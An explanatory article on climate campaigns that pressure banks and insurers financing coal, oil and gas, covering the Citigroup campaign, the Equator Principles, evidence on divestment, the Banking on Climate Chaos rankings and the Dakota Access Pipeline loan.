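# Climate campaigns against banks and insurers financing coal, oil and gas

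## How banks and insurers support fossil fuel companies, and how pressure on them is meant to work

Climate campaigns against fossil fuel financing try to slow the production and burning of coal, oil and gas by pressuring the financial firms that serve the industry. Since the early 2000s, environmental groups, students, shareholders and Indigenous organisations have asked banks to stop lending to coal miners and pipeline builders, insurers to stop covering them, and investors to sell their shares. Some institutions have responded with an exclusion policy, a public commitment not to serve certain companies or projects. Campaigners hope that a company short of money or insurance will build less. Whether it does depends on how the company funds itself and who else is willing to serve it. The campaigns' record is also relevant to the newer question of whether people worried about AI could slow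 or steer AI labs through the labs' lenders, investors and insurers.

### Where the money and the cover come from

The simplest source of money is profit. If an oil company earns $10 billion and pays $6 billion to shareholders, it can spend the remaining $4 billion, called retained earnings, on new wells without a bank's approval. Any more money must come from outside the company, either as debt, which it repays with interest, or as equity, which means selling new shares that give buyers part ownership.

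Banks finance the industry in two main ways. Project finance is money raised for one named project, such as a mine or pipeline, and repaid from its income. The sponsors usually set up a separate company to own the project and borrow the money. If the project fails, the lenders often have no claim on the sponsors' other assets, so they examine the permits, construction contracts and likely buyers closely before lending. General corporate finance consists of loans or bonds that a company may spend on any part of its business. A bank can therefore refuse to fund a particular coal mine and still lend to the mine's owner, who is free to spend the loan on the mine.

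Few banks want to make a billion-dollar loan alone. In a syndicated loan, several banks provide the money together, and one or more lead banks negotiate the terms and recruit the rest. Many corporate loans are revolving credit, in which the banks commit to a limit and the company can draw, repay and draw again, as with a credit card. Some companies hardly use the facility and keep it as a reserve.

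Banks also help companies raise money by underwriting bonds, which means arranging the bonds and selling them to investors such as pension funds and asset managers. The bank earns a fee and may hold none of the debt a week later, so a bank that has cut its own lending to an oil company can still raise just as much money for it. Investment banks sell new shares in a similar way, but only that first sale raises money for the company. When a university endowment later sells its oil shares to a hedge fund, the hedge fund pays the endowment and the oil company receives nothing.

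Insurers support fossil fuel companies by underwriting their projects, which means accepting risks in return for a premium. A pipeline or power plant needs cover for construction accidents, fire, lost income during a shutdown, and injury and pollution claims. Insurers then pass on part of these risks by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Project lenders usually require adequate cover as a condition of the loan, so a project that loses its insurance may also lose its financing. Insurers also invest the premiums they collect, often in corporate bonds, and campaigners have approached them both as underwriters and as investors.

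Commercial sources supplied 75% of the roughly $3.3 trillion invested in energy worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual survey, *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). That figure includes companies' own profits as well as bank loans, so it overstates what financiers could withhold. The IEA also reports that fossil fuel companies fund many projects from their own balance sheets, and that separate borrowing for individual projects is relatively uncommon even for power plants that burn fossil fuels.

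### From the companies to their banks

Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a campaign group based in San Francisco, used a method on banks that it had already tried on retailers. In 1999 it pressed Home Depot to stop selling wood from old-growth forests, and smaller chains then did the same, according to In These Times' *A Green Peace*. RAN chose Citigroup, then the world's largest project finance bank, as the equivalent target among lenders. *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (A)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004), the first part of a Stanford teaching case, reports that RAN meant to change Citigroup's lending first and then the rest of the industry's, so that nobody would finance mining, logging or drilling that ruined threatened forests and other habitats.

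Rainforest Action Network (RAN) opened its campaign against Citigroup in April 2000 with a letter asking the bank to stop funding fossil fuel extraction and forest destruction, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004*. RAN spoke at the bank's annual meeting a month later, and Citigroup agreed to talks, which ran for two years without a decision. Meanwhile, supporters cut up their Citigroup credit cards, students at more than 60 American colleges joined a week of protest, and schoolchildren sent valentines to the chief executive, Sandy Weill, asking him to love the Earth. RAN's campaign manager, Ilyse Hogue, dated the turning point to the summer of 2002, when scandals over the collapsed energy trader Enron and the stock analyst Jack Grubman had exposed the bank to criticism; activists later canvassed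 Weill's home town, as Baron and Yurday describe in part (C) of their case study. Lobe (2003) reported in *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* that the two sides declared a ceasefire in April 2003, a week after RAN launched advertisements urging cardholders to destroy their cards. Citigroup's full policy followed in 2004 and covered logging, indigenous areas, sensitive ecosystems and climate change.

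The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) could put pressure on Citigroup through the bank's credit cards, its campus recruiting and its chief executive's reputation. This gave neither RAN nor Citigroup power over an oil company that could get financing from other banks. In March 2011, RAN complained that Citigroup had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industries in the previous year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

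Bankers were by then working to a common standard, the Equator Principles. In October 2002 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had asked the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, to convene a meeting of project lenders. Some projects, among them the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline, had nearly lost their financing because of campaigners' protests, according to IJGlobal's *Drawing the line*, a trade-press account from the time. Ten banks adopted the principles on 4 June 2003. According to IFC (2003), they had together arranged about 30% of the world's syndicated project loans the year before. For any project costing $50 million or more, the banks would grade the environmental and social risk as high, medium or low, require an assessment if the risk was high or medium, and lend only to sponsors who could show that they were able and willing to comply.

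The Equator Principles set conditions on how sponsors build projects, and a well-documented coal plant could meet them. They carried no penalty for banks that ignored them. "The public arena will be the judge," the IFC's head, Peter Woicke, told IJGlobal. The Principles also did not cover ordinary corporate lending, as *Private Banks*, by the human rights federation FIDH, points out. Later versions lowered the threshold for project finance to $10 million and covered some corporate loans tied to a project. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), by the bank-monitoring group BankTrack, counts 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reported that four large American banks had left by March 2024, including Citigroup, one of the founders. All four said the Principles would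 continue to inform their work.

### The arithmetic of leverage

Suppose that some of a company's financiers do leave. A simple accounting identity gives the share of its planned investment that the company can then no longer pay for:

**share of investment lost = s × (1 − r) × d**

Here *s* is the share of the company's outside capital that leaves, *r* is the fraction of the departed capital that others replace, and *d* is the share of its investment that the company pays for with outside capital. *r* measures substitution, the replacement of a departing lender, investor or insurer by another.

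Two examples with assumed numbers show how widely the funding gap can vary. In the first, a coal developer plans to spend $1 billion and needs outside financing for 70% of it (*d* = 0.7). Financiers who had supplied 60% of that outside money withdraw (*s* = 0.6), which removes $420 million, and others replace a fifth of the loss (*r* = 0.2), or $84 million. The developer is $336 million short, about 34% of its plan. In the second, an oil major with plenty of cash needs outside financing for only 20% of its spending (*d* = 0.2), or $200 million for every $1 billion it plans to spend. Financiers who had supplied 30% of that outside money withdraw (*s* = 0.3), which removes $60 million, and others replace 90% of the loss (*r* = 0.9), or $54 million. The gap is $6 million, or 0.6%.

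If replacement were as easy for the coal developer as for the oil major, the coal developer's loss would drop from 34% to about 4%. If replacement were as hard for the oil major as for the coal developer, the oil major would still lose only about 5%. Even if every outside financier left for good, it would lose 20%, because its loss cannot exceed *d*. The success of a campaign against the coal developer therefore depends on how easily it can replace lost financing, while the oil major can also draw on its own profits.

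The identity understates a campaign's effect in some respects. It omits the price of money, but a company that replaces all its lenders may pay the new ones more, and a project that was barely profitable at 6% interest may not be worth building at 9%. It also treats investment as divisible, when a mine with two-thirds of its financing may not go ahead at all. In other respects the identity overstates the effect. A company can respond to a shortfall by cutting dividends, which lowers *d*, and a rival can open the mine instead. The three numbers are also linked. Each bank that leaves raises *s* and leaves fewer banks to replace the others, so *r* should fall as a campaign spreads. The identity fits insurance badly, since a lack of insurance can stop a fully financed project.

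### Whether others fill the gap

Economists have mostly doubted that *r* is low. They start from the stock market, where other investors can buy the shares that one investor shuns. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a market in which "green" investors refuse to hold polluters. The remaining investors must then hold more of the polluters' shares than they would like, with the risk concentrated among fewer people, and they do so only if the share price falls. The lower price raises the polluter's cost of capital, the return it has to offer to attract money. If that extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up, the company cleans up. With realistic numbers, green investors in the model would need to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. The paper estimates that they controlled 10% at most.

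Twenty years on, the economists Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) reached a much bleaker estimate of how far shunning companies raises their cost of capital. *The Impact of Impact Investing* bases the calculation on the share of wealth that socially conscious investors control (under 2% of the American stock market), the share of companies they shun (about a quarter) and the correlation between the returns of shunned companies and the rest. The result depends mostly on the correlation. Large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" shares rise and fall so nearly together that ordinary investors need very little inducement to swap one for the other. The resulting increase is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a company whose shareholders had required an 8% return would have to offer 8.0044%. For a significant effect, socially conscious investors would have to make up over 80% of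 the market. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices moved little when companies entered or left a leading social-responsibility index.

The estimate depends on how one counts socially conscious money, but even the higher figure is too small for the strategy to work. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business in *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that an earlier draft's figure of 0.35 basis points rose to 8 when he used a trade group's much higher count. Other researchers find that shunned companies pay more for capital. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which a one-standard-deviation drop in a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) characteristics was associated with expected returns 13 basis points higher per month, or roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. That gap is large, but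 it is a correlation across companies, and low-scoring companies may differ from high-scoring ones in ways unrelated to investors' decisions to sell.

The campaign against apartheid South Africa is a historical test of this kind of pressure. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in protest, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how share prices responded when legislators and shareholders applied pressure or companies pulled out. They found little discernible effect on banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. One explanation they offered is substitution, with the boycott mainly moving shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". Another is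 that South Africa was a very small part of these corporations' business, so little value was at stake. That second explanation limits how far the finding applies to fossil fuels, because a campaign against a coal miner targets its whole business.

All of this evidence concerns shares, and mostly shares that investors trade among themselves. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable new project also achieves little, because plenty of other investors will step in. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, reply that bank lending has many frictions that the stock market lacks. A bank that has lent to a mining company for fifteen years knows things about its managers, accounts and mines that no outsider can look up. A new bank has to learn them and has to wonder why the old one left. Lenders also specialise by region and type of loan,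 especially in project finance, so few banks could realistically replace a borrower's current lender. Under those conditions, a borrower could be hurt if a modest share of lenders left, whereas in the stock market most investors would have to leave to do similar harm.

Green and Vallee regard coal as the best case for the theory. Coal companies need a great deal of capital, borrow much of it through banks, and often build new mines and plants with project finance. The banks that had adopted coal policies by the time of the study had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt. Green and Vallee find that the affected companies borrowed less. But they also cite research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department effort to make banks drop payday lenders and certain other businesses. Only a small set of banks withdrew, and the borrowers replaced all their lost credit. Relationships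 seem to make lenders harder to replace than shareholders, but a borrower that loses two banks out of thirty will probably find another, and a company that funds itself from retained earnings doesn't need one.

### Stigma and regulation

Many campaigners would say the economists are testing the wrong thing. When Ivo Welch, who co-wrote the South African study, lectured on it in 2014, a student from the group Fossil Free UCLA told the Daily Bruin (2014) that divestment was a political tool and not an economic one. The identity above describes a direct effect, in which a company loses funding or insurance and builds less. The political effects campaigners hope for are indirect and could occur even if *r* were exactly 1.

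Campaigns are also meant to work through stigma and pressure for regulation. When well-known banks and universities publicly refuse to deal with coal, graduates may prefer to work elsewhere, and politicians may become less keen to be seen with coal executives. A campaign also gives legislators public support and arguments for regulation, and a bank that has already given up coal loans has less reason to lobby against a law that would shrink them. Neither effect would show up in a company's borrowing costs on the day a bank announces its policy, and both are hard to separate from other influences on public opinion over a decade.

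South Africa is again the usual example of a campaign working through politics. In 1986, during the campus campaign, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which imposed trade embargoes and restricted bank lending. If the campaign helped to bring that about, it had an effect that counting sold shares would miss. Welch replied that even the embargo "still seemed to have zero effect economically", judging by indicators such as the Johannesburg stock exchange. Share prices are a narrow measure of how sanctions affect a government, but the objection has some force, since a campaign that works through politics has to produce a law and that law has to be effective. Politics can also work against a campaign, as in the several American states that have passed laws against banks that restrict fossil fuel lending.

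## Banking on Climate Chaos: ranking banks by their fossil fuel financing

Campaigners who criticise a bank's fossil fuel financing, as RAN criticised Citigroup's in 2011, have to add up the bank's deals. RAN and seven other groups now do this every year for the world's largest banks and publish the results together. The other groups are BankTrack, the Sierra Club (a large American environmental organisation), the Indigenous Environmental Network, Oil Change International, the Center for Energy, Ecology and Development in the Philippines, Reclaim Finance in France and Urgewald in Germany. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), their 17th annual edition, came out in June 2026, which puts the first in 2010.

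The ranking gives campaigners a list of targets. *Global banks financed fossil fuels with $8.7 trillion since the Paris Agreement* (Rainforest Action Network, 2026), the coalition's press release, named JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) as the three worst funders, and the coalition calls the top twelve banks the "Dirty Dozen". Campaigners can also hold up some banks as examples to others. In the same release, Reclaim Finance founder Lucie Pinson cited BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole as evidence that restrictions on oil and gas companies can reduce a bank's financing, and that public pressure can bring about such restrictions. After two years of rising totals, the coalition concluded that banks would not phase out fossil fuel financing quickly enough by themselves, and called on governments to make them do so by law.

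### From one deal to a bank's total

Banking on Climate Chaos' *Research Methodology FAQ* (2026) explains how the coalition ranks banks. The coalition starts with the 65 largest banks by assets, leaving out any that arrange too little financing of any kind to matter. It then lists about 2,900 companies that extract, transport, trade, store or burn fossil fuels, counting subsidiaries separately. The list builds on Urgewald's databases of coal, oil and gas companies and includes many power companies as well as miners and drillers.

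Researchers use commercial databases such as Dealogic and Bloomberg to find the loans, bonds and new share issues that these companies arranged between 2021 and 2025. They remove any deal that a data provider has marked as green. They normally keep "sustainability-linked" loans, because the terms often leave the borrower free to expand its fossil fuel business.

Many of the companies also do business outside fossil fuels, so the coalition multiplies each deal by an adjuster, its estimate of the fossil share of the company's activity. This is usually the share of revenue that comes from fossil fuels. Without that figure, researchers may use the share of the company's electricity that comes from fossil fuels, or figures for its assets, income or parent company. When they have the data, they set a separate adjuster for each year, so that financing for a utility counts for less as it closes its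 coal plants.

The last step is to divide the deal among the banks. If researchers know what each bank contributed, they use that amount. If they know only how the banks split the fees, they divide the deal in the same proportions. Otherwise they use a formula from the research consultancy Profundo, which assigns a larger share to the bookrunners, the lead banks that organise a deal. The formula depends on the "book ratio", the number of other banks per bookrunner.

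| Book ratio | Bookrunners' combined share of a loan | Bookrunners' combined share of a bond or share issue |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All banks share equally | All banks share equally |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 75% | 75% |
| 2/3 to 1.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 40% | 75% |
| Above 3 | Falls gradually below 40% | Falls gradually below 75% |

Suppose a power company earns 60% of its revenue from fossil fuels and signs a $2 billion revolving credit facility with twelve banks, four of them bookrunners. The adjuster counts 60% of the deal, or $1.2 billion. With eight other banks and four bookrunners, the book ratio is 2, so the bookrunners share 40% of that amount, or $480 million. That adds $120 million to each bookrunner's total. The other banks share the remaining $720 million, at $90 million each.

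The result would be different if researchers knew more about the deal. If they knew that one bookrunner had committed $250 million, they would credit it with 60% of that, or $150 million. If they knew only that it had earned 15% of the fees, they would credit it with 15% of the $1.2 billion, or $180 million. The result would also be different for a $2 billion bond, where the formula would give each bookrunner $225 million and each of the other banks $37.5 million.

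If the company renews the credit facility on the same terms three years later, Banking on Climate Chaos attributes another $120 million to each bookrunner. Each bookrunner's five-year total for this client is then $240 million, even if the company never borrowed any of the money.

### The results for 2025

The 65 banks committed $906.4 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, 7.6% more than in 2024. The annual total had fallen from $906.4 billion in 2021 to $804.1 billion in 2022 and $726.6 billion in 2023, then risen to $842.6 billion in 2024. The 2025 total equals the 2021 total in nominal dollars, but American consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over those four years, so it is about $760 billion in 2021 dollars. The coalition doesn't adjust for inflation because it wants its figures to match the amounts banks committed at the time, though it accepts that inflation-adjusted figures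 could be useful for studying long-term trends.

Expansion finance, meaning financing for companies that plan new fossil fuel production, transport or power plants, rose more steeply. It reached $508.4 billion in 2025, up 27% from 2024 and 14% from 2021, with much of the increase going to companies that build pipelines and gas export terminals. The figure covers about 860 companies. A single new pipeline, coal mine or gas-fired power plant qualifies a company, and the coalition counts the fossil share of all the financing that company receives. So only part of the total will pay for new projects, and the total can jump when a large borrower announces its first new project.

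JPMorgan Chase led the ranking with $58.2 billion. It had now ranked first three years in a row and four times in five years (Banking Dive, 2026). Thirty-nine banks raised their totals in 2025, while 26 cut them. The table shows the six largest financiers and two European banks that moved in opposite directions after 2021.

| Bank | 2021 ($bn) | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 60.1 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
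| Bank of America | 42.3 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| MUFG | 46.4 | 38.8 | 47.0 |
| Mizuho | 40.4 | 41.2 | 46.5 |
| Citigroup | 47.6 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| Wells Fargo | 40.8 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| Barclays | 22.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| BNP Paribas | 20.5 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| All 65 banks | 906.4 | 842.6 | 906.4 |

MUFG increased its fossil fuel financing the most in 2025, by $8.2 billion, and Canada's BMO cut its financing the most, by $3.9 billion. La Banque Postale, a French bank that already had little fossil fuel business, became the first in the ranking to record zero.

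The coalition also compares regions using data on about 2,000 banks. Between 2021 and 2025, American banks' share of these banks' fossil fuel financing rose from 28.3% to 32.2%, and British banks' share rose from 5.1% to 5.8%. Chinese banks' share fell from 18.5% to under 16%, and European Union banks' share fell from 12.0% to 11.1%. These shifts could have occurred because American banks took on clients that European banks had dropped, or because borrowing surged among American energy companies, which received 45.4% of all the financing in 2025. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to track individual borrowers as they moved between lenders in different regions.

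Twelve banks provided 38.5% of the wider total in 2025. The coalition finds this concentration hopeful because a dozen boards and a few regulators could change a great deal. But if all twelve banks withdrew, *s*, the share of outside capital that leaves, would reach at most about 38.5% across the whole industry. Another 53 large banks and nearly 2,000 smaller ones could still replace them.

The coalition also sees a link between banks' financing and their policies, because JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Royal Bank of Canada all raised their totals in 2025 while weakening their fossil fuel policies. The evidence is mixed. DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that all of the "Dirty Dozen" had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), a UN-backed group of banks with climate targets. The alliance closed in October 2025. Yet two of the twelve, Barclays and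 Toronto-Dominion, cut their financing in 2025. Niko Lusiani, RAN's research director and a co-author of the ranking, told DeSmog that the banks behind the increase had already been financing fossil fuels heavily, though the Trump administration's policies might have contributed.

### Renewed, undrawn and missing loans

The totals measure what banks commit in a given year, which can be very different from what companies owe or spend. A five-year loan of $1 billion adds $1 billion to the five-year total, while a one-year credit facility of $1 billion that is renewed four times adds $5 billion, even though neither borrower ever owes more than $1 billion. Heavy refinancing can therefore raise a year's total without increasing what companies owe.

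Revolving credit makes up 39.7% of the financing that the coalition attributes to banks. Some banks object that a borrower may never use its credit line. The coalition replies that a company with credit lines looks safer to other lenders and can survive a fall in the oil price, and that standard industry rankings also count credit lines. That is a fair answer if the aim is to judge a bank's willingness to support a client, but a weaker one if the aim is to estimate how much money went into wells and pipelines.

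The databases rarely record bilateral loans, in which a single bank lends to a company. The coalition also leaves out private equity, public lenders, sovereign wealth funds and private credit, which consists of loans made by investment funds instead of banks. It therefore describes its totals as an undercount. The gaps can also distort the trend. If an oil driller replaces a syndicated loan with private credit, its former banks' totals fall even though the driller is borrowing as much as before.

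In 2025, only 4.2% of the financing was purely project finance, so a bank whose policy ruled out project finance but no other type of financing would hardly move in the ranking.

Borrowing conditions also have a large effect. *Bank Financing Shows Little Progress on Climate Goals* (2025), by Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, found that debt issuance rose by about 18% in 2024 for both fossil fuel and low-carbon companies, possibly because borrowing had become cheaper in major economies. The rebound in fossil fuel financing that year was partly a rebound in borrowing generally, so not all of it can be attributed to banks giving up on climate policy. Borrowing conditions may also explain part of the decline between 2021 and 2023, which campaigners might otherwise have claimed as a success.

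### How revisions change the picture

The coalition recalculates all five years for every edition. It adds companies it had missed, corrects adjusters and moves a bank's deals to its new owner after a takeover. UBS's total for 2021, for example, includes the deals of Credit Suisse, which UBS bought in 2023. The list of banks also changes. In 2026, Bank of Beijing and Bank of Jiangsu replaced Brazil's Itaú Unibanco and Russia's Sberbank.

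These revisions can be as large as the changes that make the news. Banking on Climate Chaos (2025) put the 2024 total at $869.4 billion. A year later the coalition revised that total to $842.6 billion, which is $26.8 billion less. Two banks had been replaced in the ranking, but the newcomers had provided about $2 billion more in 2024 than the banks they replaced, so revisions to the other 63 banks must have lowered the total by about $29 billion. The coalition also cut its figure for expansion finance in 2024 from $429 billion to $400 billion.

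The revised data show a smaller rebound in 2024. Financing rose by $162.5 billion, or 23%, from 2023 to 2024 in the 2025 edition, but by $116 billion, or 16%, in the 2026 edition, because the coalition had also raised its figure for 2023. Both editions show a large increase, so it seems clear that financing rose.

Individual banks' figures can change between editions. The 2025 edition put HSBC's 2024 financing at $16.2 billion, but the 2026 edition lowered this to $13.7 billion. HSBC's 2025 total of $15.9 billion is a 16% increase on the revised figure, but a 2% decrease on the one journalists had reported a year earlier. The 16% increase is the right comparison because both figures come from the same edition, which applies the same companies and adjusters to both years.

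Older editions differ even more, because in 2024 the coalition changed how it divided deals among banks. Banking on Climate Chaos (2024) warned readers not to compare its figures directly with those in earlier editions. In Sierra Club (2024), RAN's April Merleaux said the new method revealed banks' previously unreported support for fossil fuels and gave campaigners "new tools to hold them accountable".

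### The banks' objections

Barclays (2024) published a detailed complaint about that edition. The bank said the coalition appeared to count all the general corporate finance a company received and to classify it by the company's revenue, ignoring what the money was for and what the company was investing in. It also objected that money it had raised for companies decarbonising the British electricity grid seemed to count as fossil fuel finance. Barclays responded to the finding that its fossil fuel financing had risen in 2023 by saying it was financing an energy sector in transition, which needs a lot of capital.

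The objection about revenue is serious. If the power company in the example above spent its entire $2 billion loan on wind farms, the coalition would still count $1.2 billion as fossil fuel financing unless a data provider had marked the loan as green. Revenue reflects what a company built in the past, so the method overstates fossil fuel financing most for companies that are moving quickly away from fossil fuels. It can also undercount. A company with little fossil revenue could borrow to build a large gas plant, and most of the loan would not be counted. There is no obviously better way to treat general corporate finance, however, because even a loan spent on wind farms can free up the company's own cash for gas.

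In Rainforest Action Network's *Banking On Climate Chaos 2024 Coalition statement response to Barclays* (2024), the coalition rejected Barclays' claim that it had withheld its full method. It said it had sent all the banks an explanation, exchanged dozens of emails with them and given them several chances to check their deals, starting eight weeks before publication. The 2026 edition excludes companies' pure electricity transmission. Later editions still show a rise in Barclays' financing in 2023, of 20% in the 2025 edition and about 10% in the 2026 edition.

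JPMorgan made a broader objection, telling DeSmog in June 2026 that its own data reflected its activities "more comprehensively and accurately than estimates by third parties". Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. Each bank has two weeks to review the deals attributed to it, but the coalition decides whether to accept a correction. The coalition's contracts with data providers also forbid it to publish individual deals. The banks know exactly what they lent and to whom, and could publish that information.

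### Comparing fossil fuels with clean energy

BloombergNEF uses a different measure, the ratio of a bank's financing for wind, solar, grids and other low-carbon energy to its financing for oil, gas and coal. Across some 2,000 banks, the ratio was 0.89 in 2024, only 0.01 higher than in 2023. BloombergNEF cites climate scenarios in which the ratio would need to be about 4 this decade to limit warming to 1.5°C.

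The study provides a rough check on the campaigners' totals. BloombergNEF estimated that banks provided just over $2 trillion for energy supply in 2024, which at a ratio of 0.89 implies a little over $1 trillion for fossil fuels. The coalition's wider data imply about $1.1 trillion for the same year. The two estimates use different definitions and may share some of Bloomberg's deal data, but their similarity makes it unlikely that the campaigners have greatly exaggerated the scale.

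Cheap credit tends to raise both sides of a ratio at once, so a ratio gives a better idea of whether banks are changing their priorities. JPMorgan's ratio stayed at around 0.7 from 2021 to 2024. BNP Paribas raised its ratio from below 1.4 to above 2, mainly by shrinking its fossil fuel business, which supports the coalition's finding that the bank has pulled back.

The weakness of a ratio is that it can improve while fossil fuel financing grows. Banking on Business as Usual (2026), a study by Reclaim Finance, measures the same 65 banks' financing for sustainable power against their fossil fuel financing. The ratio rose from 0.59 in 2024 to 0.72 in 2025, even though fossil fuel financing went up by $64 billion, because financing for sustainable power grew faster.

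Ratios also depend heavily on what counts as clean. Reclaim Finance, which used a different set of banks from BloombergNEF and counted only sustainable power as clean, reported a ratio of 0.59 for 2024, a third lower than BloombergNEF's. According to Jessop, Furness and Kerber in *JPMorgan gives green energy finance ratio for the first time*, JPMorgan calculated that it provided $1.29 for green energy in 2023 for every dollar that went to high-carbon energy, almost twice BloombergNEF's estimate for the bank. JPMorgan had agreed to publish the figure after talks with New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, who oversees public pension money. The bank counts electricity networks, energy storage and carbon capture as low-carbon, as Banking Dive reported. In *JPMorgan Chase's Energy Financing Ratio*, BankTrack welcomed the disclosure and the inclusion of bonds, but criticised the choice of technologies.

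Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026) reported that banks earned about $3.7 billion in fees from climate-related loans and bond underwriting in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion from oil, gas and coal. In 2020, they had earned almost twice as much from fossil fuel companies as from green projects. Revolving credit may be one reason that comparing fees gives such a different result from comparing financing volumes, since it adds a great deal to the coalition's totals but earns a bank little until the company draws on it.

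## Account closures and city divestment over the Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil 1,172 miles from the Bakken oilfields of North Dakota to Illinois. It runs under Lake Oahe just north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The lake, a stretch of the Missouri River, supplies the tribe's drinking water. In September 2014 the tribe told the developer, Energy Transfer Partners, that it feared for its water and sacred sites, according to *Social Cost and Material Loss*, a case study by Fredericks, Meaney and colleagues (2020) for the Indigenous rights programme First Peoples Worldwide. The pipeline also crosses land that treaties had reserved for the Sioux before the United States took it by force. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the crossing, had ruled out a route north of the mostly white city of Bismarck, partly to protect the city's water.

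The tribe sued the Corps in July 2016, and a prayer camp that young tribal members had started grew to as many as 15,000 people. On 2 September the tribe gave the court a list of 27 burial sites and 82 stone features along the route. The company bulldozed the area the next day. In December the Corps refused permission to cross the lake, but President Trump intervened in January 2017 and the Corps reversed its decision on 8 February. The pipeline went into service on 1 June 2017, five months late.

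### The loan

The owners announced a $2.5 billion loan on 2 August 2016, days after the tribe went to court. The loan was project finance, with additional backing from what Energy Transfer (2016) called "certain guaranties", and was also for a sister line from Illinois to Texas. MPR News' *Bakken Pipeline financing complete, share sold to pay debt* (2016) put the cost of the two lines at $3.7 billion and $1 billion, so the loan covered a little over half of the total.

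Seventeen banks provided the $2.5 billion loan. Fredericks and colleagues list $235 million each from Citigroup, TD Bank and two Japanese banks, $120 million each from twelve others, including Wells Fargo, and $331 million from Norway's DNB. These amounts total more than $2.7 billion. The DNB figure probably includes its other loans to the pipeline's owners, because a DNB share of $120 million would bring the total to exactly $2.5 billion. Several banks outside this group also supported Energy Transfer Partners with corporate loans and revolving credit, and campaigners later targeted them too.

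### Closing accounts

Campaigners began to target the banks publicly in September 2016. By the following February, more than 700,000 people had signed one of six petitions, according to *Active Depositors* (Homanen, 2019). The signatories reported having $2.3 billion with the banks, though this included mortgages and credit card accounts, which are mostly customer debt. Those who had already closed their accounts had withdrawn about $55 million. American Banker's *Will big banks pay price for Dakota Pipeline?* reported that Daily Action, a liberal activist group, asked its 100,000 subscribers to leave Wells Fargo, Citigroup and the other American lenders within a day of Trump's order.

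People also entered their withdrawals on a website called Defund DAPL. Its count reached $86.2 million from personal accounts, which nobody could verify, and $4.3 billion from cities, or 98% of the total. Nearly all of the city money came from three cities that left Wells Fargo: Seattle ($3 billion), Santa Monica ($1 billion) and Davis, California ($124 million).

Seattle's council voted in February 2017 not to renew the city's contract with Wells Fargo. About $3 billion passed through the city's accounts each year, though the balance on any given day was far smaller. When the city looked for a replacement in 2018, no other bank bid, so it went back to Wells Fargo.

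### Selling a share of a loan

On 17 February 2017, more than 130 investors urged the banks to support a different route, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2017). Three of the seventeen lenders then sold their shares of the loan: the Dutch bank ING on 21 March, DNB on 26 March and BNP Paribas on 5 April. Each issued a statement supporting the tribe.

When a bank sells its share of a loan, the buyer pays the bank and collects the borrower's repayments. If the borrower hasn't yet drawn all the money, the buyer normally takes over the promise to lend the rest. The pipeline company still owes the same amount, at the same interest rate and on the same dates. In the leverage identity, the three banks' share of the loan (*s*) was about 14%, counting DNB's share as $120 million, and buyers replaced all of it (*r* = 1), so the pipeline lost no funding. Fredericks and colleagues,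 who sympathise with the campaign, agree that the sales did not deprive the company of capital.

A bank that sells its share of a loan gives up the future interest, and perhaps part of the principal if the buyer demands a discount. Fredericks and colleagues think all three banks probably took a loss, but the terms are not public. The seller also gives up the vote that lenders usually have on a borrower's requests to change or waive conditions. If the bank has doubts about the route, that vote passes to a buyer who may not share them.

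A refusal by the banks to pay out would have mattered more before 15 February 2017, when the company gained access to the last $1.4 billion of the loan (Energy Transfer, 2017). The banks had already signed the loan and might have been sued if they had refused without a contractual reason, but after that date lenders could no longer have left the builders short of cash. ING sold its share of the loan five weeks later.

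### What the delay cost the owners

Fredericks and colleagues estimate the pipeline's total cost to its owners at over $7.5 billion, half of which the owners had always planned to spend on construction. The University of Colorado, where the researchers worked, publicised the whole sum as the cost of the dispute, under the headline *Dakota Access Pipeline controversy cost companies at least $7.5 billion, study finds* (2018).

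| Item | Estimate ($bn) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planned construction | 3.78 | Budget before the protests |
| Delay to mid-November 2016 | 0.45 | Company's statement in court |
| Further delay | 1.4 to 1.8 | Company's forecasts in court, August 2016 |
| Protests | 0.3 | Company's lawsuit against environmental groups |
| Fall in Energy Transfer Partners' market value | 1.6 | Share price, August 2016 to June 2017 |
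| Total | 7.5 to 7.9 | |

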